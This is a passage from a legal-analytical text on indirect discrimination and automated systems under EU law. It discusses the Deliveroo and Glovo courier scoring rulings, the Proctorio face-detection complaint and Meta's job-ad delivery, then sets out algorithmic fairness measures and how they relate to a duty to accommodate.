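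Refusing a need-based exception can be riskier than granting it. Article 5 requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation for disabled workers. In comments published with Eichmeyer and Andréewitch's report, the Danish lawyer Christian Clasen describes two religious cases before Denmark's Board of Equal Treatment. A Seventh-day Adventist teacher lost his job after he missed a Saturday event for prospective students. The Board awarded him nine months' pay because his employer had not tried hard enough to find an alternative. A Jehovah's Witness teacher received twelve months' pay after her employer dismissed her for refusing to take part in a Christmas event. The employer had excused other staff because of holidays and knee problems.

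Group exceptions carry the highest risk, because they are direct discrimination unless the legislation specifically permits them. To count as positive action, they must address a real disadvantage in a proportionate way, and a preference in appointments must still allow each candidate to be assessed individually. If a group exception in national law is found unlawful, employers may have to give everyone else the same benefit until the legislature acts. Measures for disabled people are safer, because Article 7(2) expressly allows states to promote their integration at work.

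Eichmeyer and Andréewitch think that *Cresco* may also affect Austrian collective agreements that give Jewish employees a holiday on Yom Kippur. Those agreements are more closely linked to religious need than the Good Friday law, since observant Jews do not work on Yom Kippur, but they still name one religion. A clause that gave a day off to anyone whose faith forbids work on a major festival would protect observant Jewish employees with less legal risk.

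## What have courts and equality bodies decided about automated systems that treat everyone alike?

Two Italian courts have found indirect discrimination in software that food delivery platforms used to score their couriers. The scores determined who could choose shifts first, but did not reflect why a courier had missed a shift or worked less than others. In the Netherlands, a student complained that exam software was worse at recognising the faces of people with dark skin. These decisions by national courts and an equality body are not binding in other Member States, but they show how the ban on indirect discrimination applies to automated systems.

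### How Deliveroo's booking system worked

Three local unions in the CGIL confederation sued Deliveroo in Bologna in December 2019. The Tribunale di Bologna (2020), a court of first instance, ruled for them on 31 December 2020. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes the order as unprecedented in Europe.

Couriers could book their work sessions a week ahead. Every Monday, the calendar opened in three stages: at 11:00 for the 15% of couriers with the best statistics, at 15:00 for the next 25%, and at 17:00 for everyone else. Each group could book only what the earlier ones had left. Antonio Prisco, a courier who had been in all three groups, testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. Couriers could also log in without a booking if their zone still had a free session, but Prisco said he had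 never found one.

Two figures covering a courier's last 14 days of work determined his group. "Reliability" fell if he booked a session but did not log in within its first 15 minutes. "Participation" measured how often he was available from 20:00 to 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, when most people order food.

Deliveroo told the court that couriers could cancel a session until it began without affecting their statistics. But its website warned that if they cancelled less than 24 hours ahead, that day would count among the 14 and might lower their statistics. Prisco said that a late cancellation had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him into the third group. The judge, Chiara Zompì, found that late cancellation could harm a courier's statistics, at least through the participation figure. Deliveroo had never explained how it calculated the statistics, and she held that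 it was up to the company to do so, which helps claimants because they can rarely see how such a system works.

### Why the reason for an absence mattered

The unions were mainly concerned about strikes. A courier who cancelled more than 24 hours ahead kept his score, but he also gave Deliveroo time to replace him, which defeated the purpose of striking. The company replied that he could log in and then deliver nothing. Zompì answered that the app allowed him to log in only from inside the delivery zone, so he would have to go to work to strike. A courier who was ill, or had a sick child at home, could not normally travel to the zone to log in.

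Deliveroo acknowledged that it did not know why couriers were absent and did not want to know, which it considered appropriate because they were self-employed. Zompì considered the scoring system potentially discriminatory because it ignored these reasons, treating a courier who stayed away for a trivial reason the same as one who was on strike, ill, disabled or caring for a sick child. She wrote that indirect discrimination typically consists of treating different situations alike, which is contrary to the second half of Aristotle's formula.

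Deliveroo's practice weakened its case. Its only witness said that staff corrected a courier's statistics in two situations, when an accident stopped him from working his next shifts and when the site crashed. A program then simulated his participation in the sessions he had missed. Deliveroo could therefore take account of reasons for absence, and it had chosen which ones to accept. British Airways' exceptions to its uniform code had counted against it in the same way in *Eweida*.

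The company hardly tried to justify the system. It relied on the couriers' self-employed status and argued that the rules helped couriers as a whole by freeing sessions that others would not use. Zompì objected that a courier could not excuse a late cancellation or an absence by proving a legally recognised reason. She did not object to a booking system or to rewarding people who cancelled early.

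This in effect requires accommodation, through an exception based on need. But the order is limited authority for a duty to accommodate in EU law. Its formal finding concerns strikers. Zompì protected them by following the Italian Court of Cassation's view that "belief" includes trade union activity. Two years later, in *LF v SCRL*, the CJEU said that Directive 2000/78 does not cover trade union beliefs, so the strikers' protection comes from Italian law. Zompì's remarks about illness and disability are brief, and EU law does not treat an ordinary illness as a disability.

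A better defence might also have changed the result. Under *Pauni*, the CJEU's ruling on sick-leave limits, a platform that proved it needed reliable bookings might keep using its score, provided disabled couriers could still receive reasonable accommodation.

Deliveroo had stopped using the statistics on 2 November 2020 and asked the court to close the case. Zompì refused, because the company still denied that it had discriminated and the unions still wanted a ruling and damages. She could no longer order Deliveroo to change the system, but she awarded the unions €50,000, partly as a deterrent. She also ordered the company to publish her decision on its website and in the platform's "frequently asked questions", and to pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*.

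### Was it direct discrimination?

Judge Zompì classified the system as indirect discrimination, but De Petris (2024), in *Il potenziale discriminatorio multifattoriale dell’algoritmo di Glovo*, reports that Marzia Barbera thinks the judge could have found direct discrimination. Barbera relies on *CHEZ* and argues that the system's designers could reasonably have known or foreseen its effects. Maria Vittoria Ballestrero and Gisella De Simone do not think that knowingly using a criterion with such effects is enough to make discrimination direct. For De Simone, it is direct only if the criterion, like pregnancy, is typical of the protected group and found in nobody else.

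Barbera's argument is hard to limit, because an employer can foresee a rule's effects once a worker has complained about it. Almost any rule the employer then kept would become direct discrimination, and it would lose the general defence of objective justification. The unions alleged that Deliveroo introduced priority booking just as couriers began to strike in 2017 and 2018, which would have supported a narrower argument. If they had proved that Deliveroo chose the system to discourage strikes, *CHEZ* would have supported a finding of direct discrimination despite the neutral criteria. Zompì made no finding on this point, and classifying the discrimination as indirect made little difference to Deliveroo, which lost even with the wider defence available.

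De Petris agrees that the discrimination was indirect, because people outside the protected groups also miss shifts. But she notes that Deliveroo's system followed fixed rules written by people. Software that learns its own criteria from data may use one that is intrinsically linked to a protected ground, even though nobody chose it, and she thinks that could be direct discrimination.

### Glovo's excellence score

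The unions' branches in Palermo brought a wider claim against Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy. Foodinho's "excellence score" also determined which couriers could book first. The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) found on 17 November 2023 that three of the four parts of the score were discriminatory.

| Part of the score | What it measured | Whom it disadvantaged, according to the court |
|---|---|---|
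| Customer ratings | Customers' reviews | The unions did not challenge this part |
| Contribution | Deliveries in the last 28 days | Couriers held back by age, disability, or personal or family circumstances |
| High-demand hours | Work around dinner time at weekends and on public holidays | The same couriers, and Jewish couriers who keep the Sabbath |
| No-shows | Absences from booked sessions | Couriers on strike |

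The unions did not name any victims or describe a particular incident. The judge, Fabio Montalto, allowed the claim because Italian law lets unions challenge discrimination against a group whose members nobody can immediately identify. He required the unions to show a real potential for harm, but not to provide statistics.

Foodinho replied that the score affected only the choice of sessions, not the number of orders a courier received, and that few sessions filled up. Montalto considered the first choice of working hours an advantage in itself, and some sessions did fill up. The company had also defended the penalty for no-shows by saying it protected couriers who wanted those sessions, which made it hard to argue that sessions were not scarce.

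His central finding was that a company that makes couriers compete for work may not deliberately ignore their individual circumstances. Couriers who are older, disabled or needed at home are at a disadvantage in that competition. (The unions had also alleged sex discrimination, but the decree Montalto applied does not cover sex.) Read literally, the finding comes close to a general duty to accommodate, which is further than the CJEU has gone for any ground except disability.

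Montalto did not have to weigh that duty against the needs of the business, because Foodinho did not identify any specific needs. It mentioned the freedom to conduct a business only in general terms and otherwise insisted that the score existed for the couriers' benefit. Yet a food delivery company has an obvious reason to reward people who work on Saturday evenings. De Petris accepts that efficiency is a legitimate aim, but doubts that a score needs to penalise people for absences that the law protects. The company could have programmed the score to distinguish protected absences from unjustified ones.

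That correction works well for missed shifts but less well for the contribution score. A 60-year-old courier who cycles slowly may never miss a shift and still make fewer deliveries than his colleagues. To accommodate him, Glovo might have to count hours instead of deliveries, or give deliveries less weight. *Nobel Plastiques* suggests that Glovo would have to make reasonable accommodation for disabled couriers before counting their deliveries. Older couriers who are not disabled have no right to reasonable accommodation under the directive.

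### Rest days and strikes

The unions argued that Muslims and Adventists could not work on Fridays, Jews on Saturdays or Christians on Sundays, and that the high-demand hours therefore disadvantaged all of them. Foodinho answered that everyone could combine the work with their religion. Montalto accepted the claim for Jewish couriers because, although they could still work some high-demand hours, they had fewer to choose from than their competitors. He rejected it for Christians, whose faith in his view allows them to work on Sundays, and for Muslims and Adventists, because the high-demand hours fell only on Saturdays and Sundays.

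He was mistaken about Seventh-day Adventists, who keep the Sabbath from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday and so are in much the same position as observant Jews. He also did not consider that in a Sicilian winter the Sabbath ends well before dinner on Saturday, so the disadvantage may be greatest in summer. Under Deliveroo's system, which also counted Friday evenings, it would have lasted all year.

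Despite these flaws, the ruling shows that a worker may not need to prove much. The score did not stop Jewish couriers from working, and Sunday shifts also earned them points, but their smaller chance to improve their score was enough to require a justification.

Foodinho said that no-shows made up only 5% of the score and that strikers could avoid the penalty by checking in and refusing every order. Montalto compared this to going to the workplace and refusing to work there. Staying at home is an equally lawful way to strike, and the company could not dictate which way strikers chose. He went further than Zompì by holding that letting couriers declare why they were absent would not be enough, because strikers are free not to announce that they are striking. A platform cannot excuse strikers without knowing who they are, so if it may not ask, its safest course is to stop penalising no-shows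 altogether.

### What the platforms changed

Montalto ordered Foodinho to end the discrimination and, after consulting the unions, to adopt a plan for removing its effects. He did not prescribe a new formula. The company had to pay the unions €40,000, the full amount they had requested, and publish the judgment in a national newspaper and on its recruitment page. He refused to impose a €500 penalty for each day of delay, because compliance would mean substantially rethinking how the company organised its work. He also found no legal basis for ordering it to assess the impact of its automated systems.

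According to a judgment of 10 December 2025 by the Tribunale di Milano, Foodinho abolished booking and all forms of reward scoring in May 2025, and couriers can now log in freely. The company said it was following the case law. Both platforms removed the contested rule for everyone instead of adding exceptions for protected absences. Couriers therefore don't have to disclose an illness or a religion, but those at Deliveroo lost the guaranteed access to work that their contract had given them for each session they booked and confirmed.

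The Milan case concerned health and safety, not discrimination. A safety representative for Palermo and Trapani complained that Foodinho had not properly assessed the dangers its couriers faced, such as traffic, heat and robbery. The court ordered the company to consult him and to assess how these risks differ by pregnancy, age, gender, type of contract and origin. The company must therefore find out how the same work affects different people, a duty the Palermo court had been unable to impose for the score. The order does not by itself oblige the company to adjust the work for anyone. The representative also asked for an assessment of the stress caused by automated ranking, but the court refused, partly because the score no longer existed.

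### When software fails to find a face

The Palermo unions had also challenged Glovo's facial recognition, which couriers had to pass at least once a day so that nobody else could use their accounts. A courier who failed too many times could not book new sessions until the company had checked his identity. The unions objected that the limit varied by city, with 8 failed attempts allowed in Palermo and 6 in Padua but 17 in Turin and 18 in L'Aquila. They did not complain that the system worked badly for some faces.

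Montalto rejected this claim because couriers in different cities did not compete, and the limit depended on where they worked, not where they came from. Glovo had based the limit on how often it found people illegally passing on their accounts, and he considered the check a proportionate way to fight the exploitation of workers. He did not have to decide whether the software recognised all couriers equally well.

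Researchers had already shown that such systems can be much less accurate for some people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs' highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study is now old and tested face classification rather than face detection, so it cannot establish how a particular product performs today.

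Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, took her exams at home in 2020–21. The university used Proctorio, a program that used the webcam to check whether a student was present. She repeatedly received messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark", and sat her exams with a lamp shining in her face.

Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body. Its decisions are not binding and it cannot award damages, according to Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*. The institute's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains its interim finding of December 2022. Pocornie could not examine the software, so the institute let her rely on general evidence, as the CJEU allows when a claimant has no access to better data. Academic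 research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin, and the university agreed that she had had some trouble. Together, these facts shifted the burden of proof.

The university's evidence did not yet meet that burden. Proctorio's supplier cited an outside study that nobody else could read, and the university's own data did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students. The institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

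In October 2023 the institute found that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes the institute as finding that the university had shown she did not have more problems than other students, and that one slow verification and a restart had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. The institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

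Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights tech november 2023* (2023) criticises the decision. The digital rights group had analysed the university's statistical report, written by one of the university's own professors, and concluded that it did not prove that the software was free of discrimination. The group also objects that the institute considered Pocornie's case in isolation.

The second objection is strong, because one student's record is weak evidence of how a program performs overall. Suppose the software fails to find a face in 5% of attempts by light-skinned students and 10% of attempts by dark-skinned students. Over ten independent attempts, about 35% of the dark-skinned students would still have no failures (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Each of them would have had no more trouble than average, even though the software was twice as likely to fail her on each attempt. The log data may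 also have understated what Pocornie went through, because if a lamp prevented a failure, the log would show a normal exam.

On the other hand, she had complained about her own treatment, and a body that decides individual complaints can reasonably ask whether the complainant was worse off. The Palermo court could examine the risk to a whole group because the unions had sued over that risk.

Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the institute also did not blame the university for failing to test Proctorio in advance, because the university had been under pressure in the pandemic and had relied on the supplier's information. That reasoning would help a university buying such software now less. Pocornie did win on the university's handling of her complaint, which took seven months. The institute attributed the delay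 to racial discrimination, and the university apologised.

The institute's test was whether the software worked as well for Pocornie as for others, and neither its interim nor its final decision required an exception for dark-skinned students. An exception, such as letting her log in through a human invigilator, would have spared her from using the lamp but left the software unchanged. It would also have treated light skin as the norm and hers as the special case, which is what MacKinnon objects to in much of equality law.

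### Who sees a job advertisement

In February 2025, the same institute ruled against Meta over job advertisements on Facebook. It found that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing "typically female professions" to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The case began with experiments by the campaign group Global Witness. According to a CNN story carried by KVIA, advertisements for mechanics in these experiments went mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. Meta could not show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and the institute said the company must revise it.

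Global Witness's evidence suited its claim better than Pocornie's suited hers. Global Witness could place advertisements and compare how many women and men saw them, whereas a student has only her own exams to go on. A student also notices when a login fails, but someone who is never shown a vacancy has no such sign that anything went wrong, so this kind of discrimination might not come to light without such tests.

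The problem was almost the reverse of Deliveroo's, since Meta's software gave women and men different results when they should have had the same chance to see a vacancy. The institute did not require Meta to accommodate anyone. A woman looking for work as a mechanic may miss a vacancy because of what other women tend to click on. Meta might describe this as responding to differences between its users, but it is not responding to a need of her own, as Deliveroo would be if it accommodated a courier who needs Saturday off.

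## Which measures of algorithmic fairness reflect a duty to accommodate?

A fairness measure is a statistic that compares how an automated system treats different groups or individuals. Developers use such measures to check software that, for example, ranks job applicants or decides which couriers can choose their shifts first. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) reports the common view that the ban on indirect discrimination obliges rule-makers to accommodate protected differences. If that view is right, a useful measure should give a bad result for software that ignores those differences. Some of the best-known measures do not, because they don't assess the choice of what the software is trained to predict.

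### A model that never makes a mistake

Suppose a delivery platform has 1,000 riders, and 100 of them observe a weekly religious rest day. Each month has 20 peak slots, 8 of which fall on the rest day. Riders who work at least 10 peak slots earn priority in booking. A rider without a rest day can reach 10 by working half the slots, but an observant rider has to work 10 of the remaining 12, or 83%. Priority goes to 450 of the 900 riders without a rest day and 10 of the 100 observant riders.

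The platform trains a model to predict who will reach 10 slots and gives those riders priority in advance. The model is always right, so it selects 50% of one group and 10% of the other. (The Palermo court found a similar disadvantage for Jewish couriers in Glovo's score, which counted past work.)

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a rider reaches the target of 10 slots, and Ŷ = 1 means the model gives her priority. G is her group, and P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the probability that a rider in group a gets priority.

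### What the measures compare

The simplest approach is to leave out the protected characteristic. If X is everything the platform records about a rider except her religion, the decision may depend only on X:

Ŷ = f(X)

This is formal equality, and it matches the core of the ban on direct discrimination. The platform's model passes because it uses only shift records, and the Greek height limit would pass because it did not mention sex. But other data can reveal a characteristic that the developer has left out. Weerts and colleagues discuss a CV-screening program that Amazon was developing in 2017, which marked applicants down for belonging to a women's chess team. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data would not have prevented that. Amazon said it never used the program.

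Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed treating similar individuals similarly. If d(i, j) measures how much riders i and j differ in the respects that matter, the rule is:

if d(i, j) ≈ 0, then P(Ŷᵢ = 1) ≈ P(Ŷⱼ = 1)

This is the first half of Aristotle's formula. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) objects that it only replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining d. Westen and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (cited by Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, 2026) made much the same objection to the formula itself. For example, suppose an observant rider works 6 peak slots and a colleague without a rest day works 9. The colleague has done more if the platform counts slots. If it counts slots worked as a share of those each rider could work, the observant rider has done more,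 with 50% against 45%.

Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, means that each group is equally likely to get the benefit:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

This measure is closest to equality of results, and the model fails it by 40 percentage points. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point out in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that some of the tests European courts use for indirect discrimination match this measure, although courts do not expect exactly equal rates.

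Equal error rates, or equalised odds, takes account of whether each person reached the target:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The same proportion of each group must get priority among riders who reach 10 slots, and the proportion who get it by mistake among those who do not must also be equal across groups. This resembles the narrow form of equality of opportunity, in which people who meet the standard have the same chance whatever their group. The platform's model meets both conditions because it selects everyone who reaches 10 slots and nobody else.

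Conditional demographic disparity compares groups after sorting people by a factor that might explain the difference between them. Take all the riders who share some attribute R. Let Aᵣ be the protected group's share of those who get the benefit, and Dᵣ its share of those who do not. There is a disparity if:

Dᵣ > Aᵣ

Wachter and colleagues recommend conditional demographic disparity in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* and illustrate it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. In the published figures for six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. Adjusted for department, the figures are 42% and 40%, a slight advantage for women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

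This approach is the most like the legal test of the five, because it starts from a group's disadvantage and then allows for an explanation. But someone has to decide whether the explanation is good. At Berkeley, for example, one could still ask why the departments that women preferred had so few places.

### Changing what the model predicts

Now suppose the platform changes its target, so that a rider earns priority by working at least half of the peak slots outside her rest day, if she has one. Nothing changes for the other 900 riders, but an observant rider now needs 6 slots out of 12, and 50 of the 100 observant riders work that many. The platform trains a new model, which again predicts perfectly.

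| Measure | Old target: 10 peak slots | New target: half of the slots outside the rest day |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out religion | Passes | Doubtful, because the platform must know the rest day |
| Equal selection rates | Fails (50% and 10%) | Passes (50% and 50%) |
| Equal error rates | Passes | Passes |
| Conditional disparity among riders with the same number of slots | Passes | Fails, to the disadvantage of riders without a rest day |
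| Conditional disparity among riders with the same share of available slots | Fails | Passes |

Equal error rates cannot distinguish the two models, because neither makes any errors against its own target, and more data would not change that. The measure shows the fault only if someone checks the old model against the new target. Of the riders who meet the new target, the old model gave priority to all 450 who have no rest day but only 10 of the 50 observant riders. To run that check, however, the platform must already have accepted that it should judge observant riders by the slots they can work, and that choice of target is the accommodation.

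Real models make mistakes, but the problem remains. If p is the proportion of a group that reaches the target, t the proportion of those riders whom the model selects, and f the proportion of the others whom it selects by mistake, then:

selection rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

If t and f are the same for both groups, the selection rates differ by (t − f) times the difference in p. For the perfect model, the gap is 1 × 40, or 40 points. For a worse model that selects 80% of those who reach 10 slots and 20% of those who do not, the gap is 0.6 × 40, or 24 points. The worse model looks fairer by this measure only because it makes more mistakes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) illustrates the same conflict with graphs, and criticises legal practice for relying on equal selection rates. That criticism has less force in EU law, because unequal rates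 do not by themselves make a rule unlawful. They can only show a disadvantage, which the employer may then justify.

Whether EU law requires the new target depends on why the platform rewards peak work. The platform could argue that it needs riders on the rest day too, and that a rider who works 9 peak slots is more useful than one who works 6. This argument is serious if rest-day slots go unfilled, but much weaker if other riders readily take them, because the new target would then serve the platform's aim just as well. None of the measures in the table counts unfilled slots.

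The platform could produce the same result by keeping the old target and lowering the limit to 6 slots for members of a particular religion. That group exception would carry the same legal risks as the Austrian Good Friday law. Weerts and colleagues compare separate cut-offs for different groups to positive action, which EU law permits within strict limits but does not require. Defining the target by each rider's rest day makes the exception depend on need. Letting every rider name one day a week that does not count, for any reason, would be safer still, although more of the other 900 riders would then qualify.

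Counterfactual fairness is closer to accommodation than equal error rates are. As Weerts and colleagues explain, it compares the model's decision about a person with the decision it would have made if she had belonged to another group. An observant rider who works 6 of her 12 slots might have worked 10 of 20 if she had no rest day, and the old model would then have given her priority. But nobody can observe how much she would have worked. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) develops a test with EU indirect discrimination in mind, but acknowledges that comparing similar people requires agreement on what makes them similar.

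### Measures that preserve existing bias

In their work on bias preservation, Wachter and colleagues explain in general terms what happens in the rider example. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a perfect model always satisfies it. A perfect model reproduces the data it learned from, including any injustice in them. Of 20 measures listed in a 2018 review, they classify 13 as bias preserving, including equal error rates. Equal selection rates and conditional disparity are "bias transforming" because a perfect model can fail them, so the developer has to decide which differences between groups are acceptable.

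Wachter and colleagues' main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to predict school-leaving grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams. It relied partly on each school's earlier results, so strong pupils at schools with weak results received lower grades than they deserved. This disproportionately affected pupils from ethnic minorities. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked as designed, since its purpose was to match past results.

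They also warn about targets that stand in for something harder to measure. A bank may predict credit scores when it wants to know who will repay, and the police may predict arrests when they want to know who will commit crimes. Comparing error rates shows whether the model predicts arrests equally well for each group, but not whether the police arrest some groups more readily. The platform's count of peak slots is also a stand-in if the platform's purpose is to reward commitment.

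The name "bias transforming" overstates what a test for conditional disparity does, though, because a model can pass and still preserve the whole disadvantage. The old model passes if the developer compares only riders with the same number of slots. Wachter and colleagues recognise that developers may choose convenient conditions, and want them to publish their choices so that others can challenge them.

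They argue that in a field with a history of inequality, an accurate model that satisfies a bias-preserving measure will often reproduce that inequality. A claimant could use that history as evidence of discrimination, and the company would then have to justify its system. It might struggle to show that using a bias-preserving measure was necessary, because less harmful measures exist.

The point about evidence is persuasive, since a claimant needs to show only that a rule *would* put a group at a disadvantage. The point about necessity is weaker, because a court examines the rule that affects people, and a measure developers use to test a model is not usually that rule. In the rider example, the less harmful alternative is the new target, and the platform can still argue that this target serves the business less well. The recommendation to use bias-transforming measures also assumes that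 EU law aims at substantive equality, but scholars disagree about how far the courts pursue that aim.

Wachter and colleagues also do not think that developers should always equalise selection rates. If a bank did so without considering income, it might lend to people who could not repay, and some of them could go bankrupt. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, give two counterexamples to the idea that equal selection rates are called for if, and only if, the differences between groups come from unjust social disparities or errors of measurement. The idea works well as a rough guide for biased exam marks, but a rest day is harder to classify. The platform counts the slots correctly, so any injustice must lie in rewarding work on days when some riders cannot work. A formula cannot settle whether the timetable is neutral or designed around riders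 without a rest day, which is the original dispute about accommodation.

### Why no score proves that a system is lawful

EU law does not specify which value of which fairness measure makes a system legal. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter and colleagues explain that courts instead decide in each case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, what evidence to admit and whether the defendant has a justification, an approach the paper calls "contextual equality". A developer who builds fixed answers to these questions into software takes over decisions that belong to judges, and may choose the answers that suit the company.

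The choice of groups alone can change the result. Suppose 300 of the 900 riders without a rest day are also religious, and half of those 300 qualify for priority. If the platform compares all religious riders with all non-religious riders, the selection rates under the old target are 40% and 50%. The gap falls from 40 points to 10, although the model treats every rider as before. The CJEU's choice of comparator in the headscarf cases had a similar effect.

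The problem is worse because courts use statistics inconsistently. Wachter and colleagues found that courts sometimes ask whether the protected group makes up most of the people a rule disadvantages. Observant riders are 90 of the 540 riders without priority, or 17%, so the platform has no case to answer under that test. Yet they are only 2% of the riders with priority. A test that requires a majority gives the least protection to the smallest groups. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a ban on beards. Even if every Sikh man in Britain has a beard, Sikhs are only about 2% of men there with facial hair, so they could never be a majority of those affected.

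They therefore want software to produce standard statistics that companies can use to detect possible discrimination and judges can use to assess it. Conditional demographic disparity would show how large a gap is and what might explain it, and the judge would decide whether the gap is lawful.

Weerts and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining the assumptions behind each measure. Using equal selection rates assumes that the recorded outcome should not determine who deserves the benefit, perhaps because the records are biased. Using equal error rates to distribute a benefit assumes that the existing situation is acceptable. EU non-discrimination law serves several purposes, from redistributing opportunities to accommodating different ways of life, and these may require different assumptions. Weerts and colleagues therefore advise developers to ask why a particular distribution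 is right in its context and who should bear the burden of inequality.

They also suggest, relying on Kokott's opinion in *YS v NK*, that a gap matters more if it reinforces structural inequality, but the CJEU did not take up that part of her opinion.

Weerts and colleagues warn that a model's high accuracy on past data is poor evidence in a company's defence if the data measure people's abilities badly. The platform's model identifies the riders who will reach 10 slots with 100% accuracy, but this is no evidence that the business needs riders to work 10 slots.

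### Recent work on the gap between measures and law

Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, describes the danger of "fairness hacking", in which a company picks whichever measure makes its system look fair. The rider platform could truthfully report equal error rates and say nothing about selection rates. Grazioso and colleagues note that neither the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, nor EU data protection law specifies how to measure bias. They add that equal selection rates neither prove nor rule out discrimination. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which deals with hiring software, warns that a court may find discrimination even if a system does well on a fairness measure, but considers such measures valuable for identifying risks.

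Experiments also suggest that no single technical correction will suit every case. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained models on three widely used datasets while constraining them to select groups at more equal rates. The results varied by dataset, and the study concluded that whether such a system is legally fair depends on the case and the justification.

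*Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) takes up a proposal to base fairness measures on the legal test of proportionality. This is promising because it would account for the alternatives to a rule, which the usual measures leave out. The platform could try several targets and report the selection rates of both groups and the number of unfilled peak slots under each. A court could then see how much of a burden accommodation would place on the business, though it would still have to decide how much is too much.

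### When equal selection rates hide a problem

The platform could equalise its selection rates without accommodating anyone. It could keep the old target and give priority to another 40 observant riders chosen at random, including some who hardly work at all. Or it could cut the number of other riders with priority from 450 to 90, so that both groups have a rate of 10%. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) considers equal selection rates particularly easy to manipulate. Weerts and colleagues point out that some correction techniques reduce the advantaged group's benefits, whereas *Milkova* and *Cresco* require levelling up until new rules are in place.

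Another problem arises when a system has more than two outcomes. Suppose a booking calendar has three stages, like Deliveroo's, and 16% of riders without a rest day are in the first group and 24% in the second, compared with 6% and 34% of observant riders. Since 40% of both kinds of rider can book before the last group, a developer who treats the first two groups as a single "priority" category will find no disparity, although the first group gets a much better choice of sessions. Grazioso and colleagues developed measures for several outcomes because merging categories can conceal such differences.

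The most serious difficulty concerns disabled people, whom employers must accommodate individually. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) warns that equal selection rates may hide discrimination against smaller groups, such as people who take an aptitude test with assistive technology. Suppose 1,000 applicants without a disability and 100 disabled applicants take an online test, and 20% of each group pass. The test does not support screen readers, and all ten disabled applicants who use them fail. The overall rates are still equal because 20 of the other 90 disabled applicants pass, which is slightly more than 20%.

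Ten screen-reader users are too few for their results to show reliably whether the test works for them. Even if it worked perfectly and each had a 20% chance of passing, all ten would fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). An employer could learn more by trying the test with a screen reader. Under Article 5, an applicant who needs an accessible version does not have to prove anything about other applicants' pass rates.

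She or someone else does have to notice that something is wrong. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) observes that giving disabled jobseekers more chances to take such tests leaves open whether the tests are fair. It adds that applicants may struggle to request accommodation from an opaque hiring system, because they may not notice how it disadvantages them and employers may have little incentive to examine its recommendations.

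## What must those who build and use automated systems do?

An employer that uses software to choose staff must justify using it if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, just as the Greek police had to justify their height limit. The aim is rarely hard to justify, since every employer wants capable workers. Employers will usually defend the means by pointing to the accuracy of the model's predictions, which is often a weaker defence than it seems.

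### When is accuracy a good enough reason?

Developers usually measure accuracy by testing a model on past cases kept out of its training data. The result shows how often the model's outputs match the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes were managers' decisions, high accuracy means only that the model usually reproduces what the managers decided.

Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool illustrates the problem. The company had hired mainly men for technical jobs, and the tool learned from this pattern to mark down CVs that suggested the applicant was a woman. Weerts and colleagues point out that the tool was not necessarily less accurate for women than for men. They offer two explanations for the hiring pattern. Managers may have misjudged able women, which would make their decisions a poor measure of ability, or society may have discouraged women from technical work, leaving fewer suitable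 candidates.

The first explanation does more to weaken a defence based on accuracy. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 applications, 800 from men and 200 from women, and a quarter of each group could have done the job well. Managers hired all 200 able men but only 20 of the 50 able women. A model that copies these decisions perfectly is 100% accurate on the record, yet it rejects 60% of the able women. A better model would select all 250 able applicants. It would disagree with the managers about 30 women, so its measured accuracy would be only 97%, and a company that relied on this measure would choose the worse model.

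In the 1980s, a British medical school used a computer program that it had trained on earlier admissions decisions. The staff who made those decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*).

Some lawyers nevertheless expect most models to pass the justification test. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) discusses legal scholar Philipp Hacker's argument that an employer need not explain which factors produced a score. He thinks a model with significant predictive accuracy will probably be more effective than human judgment, so an employer can convincingly say that no less harmful method works as well.

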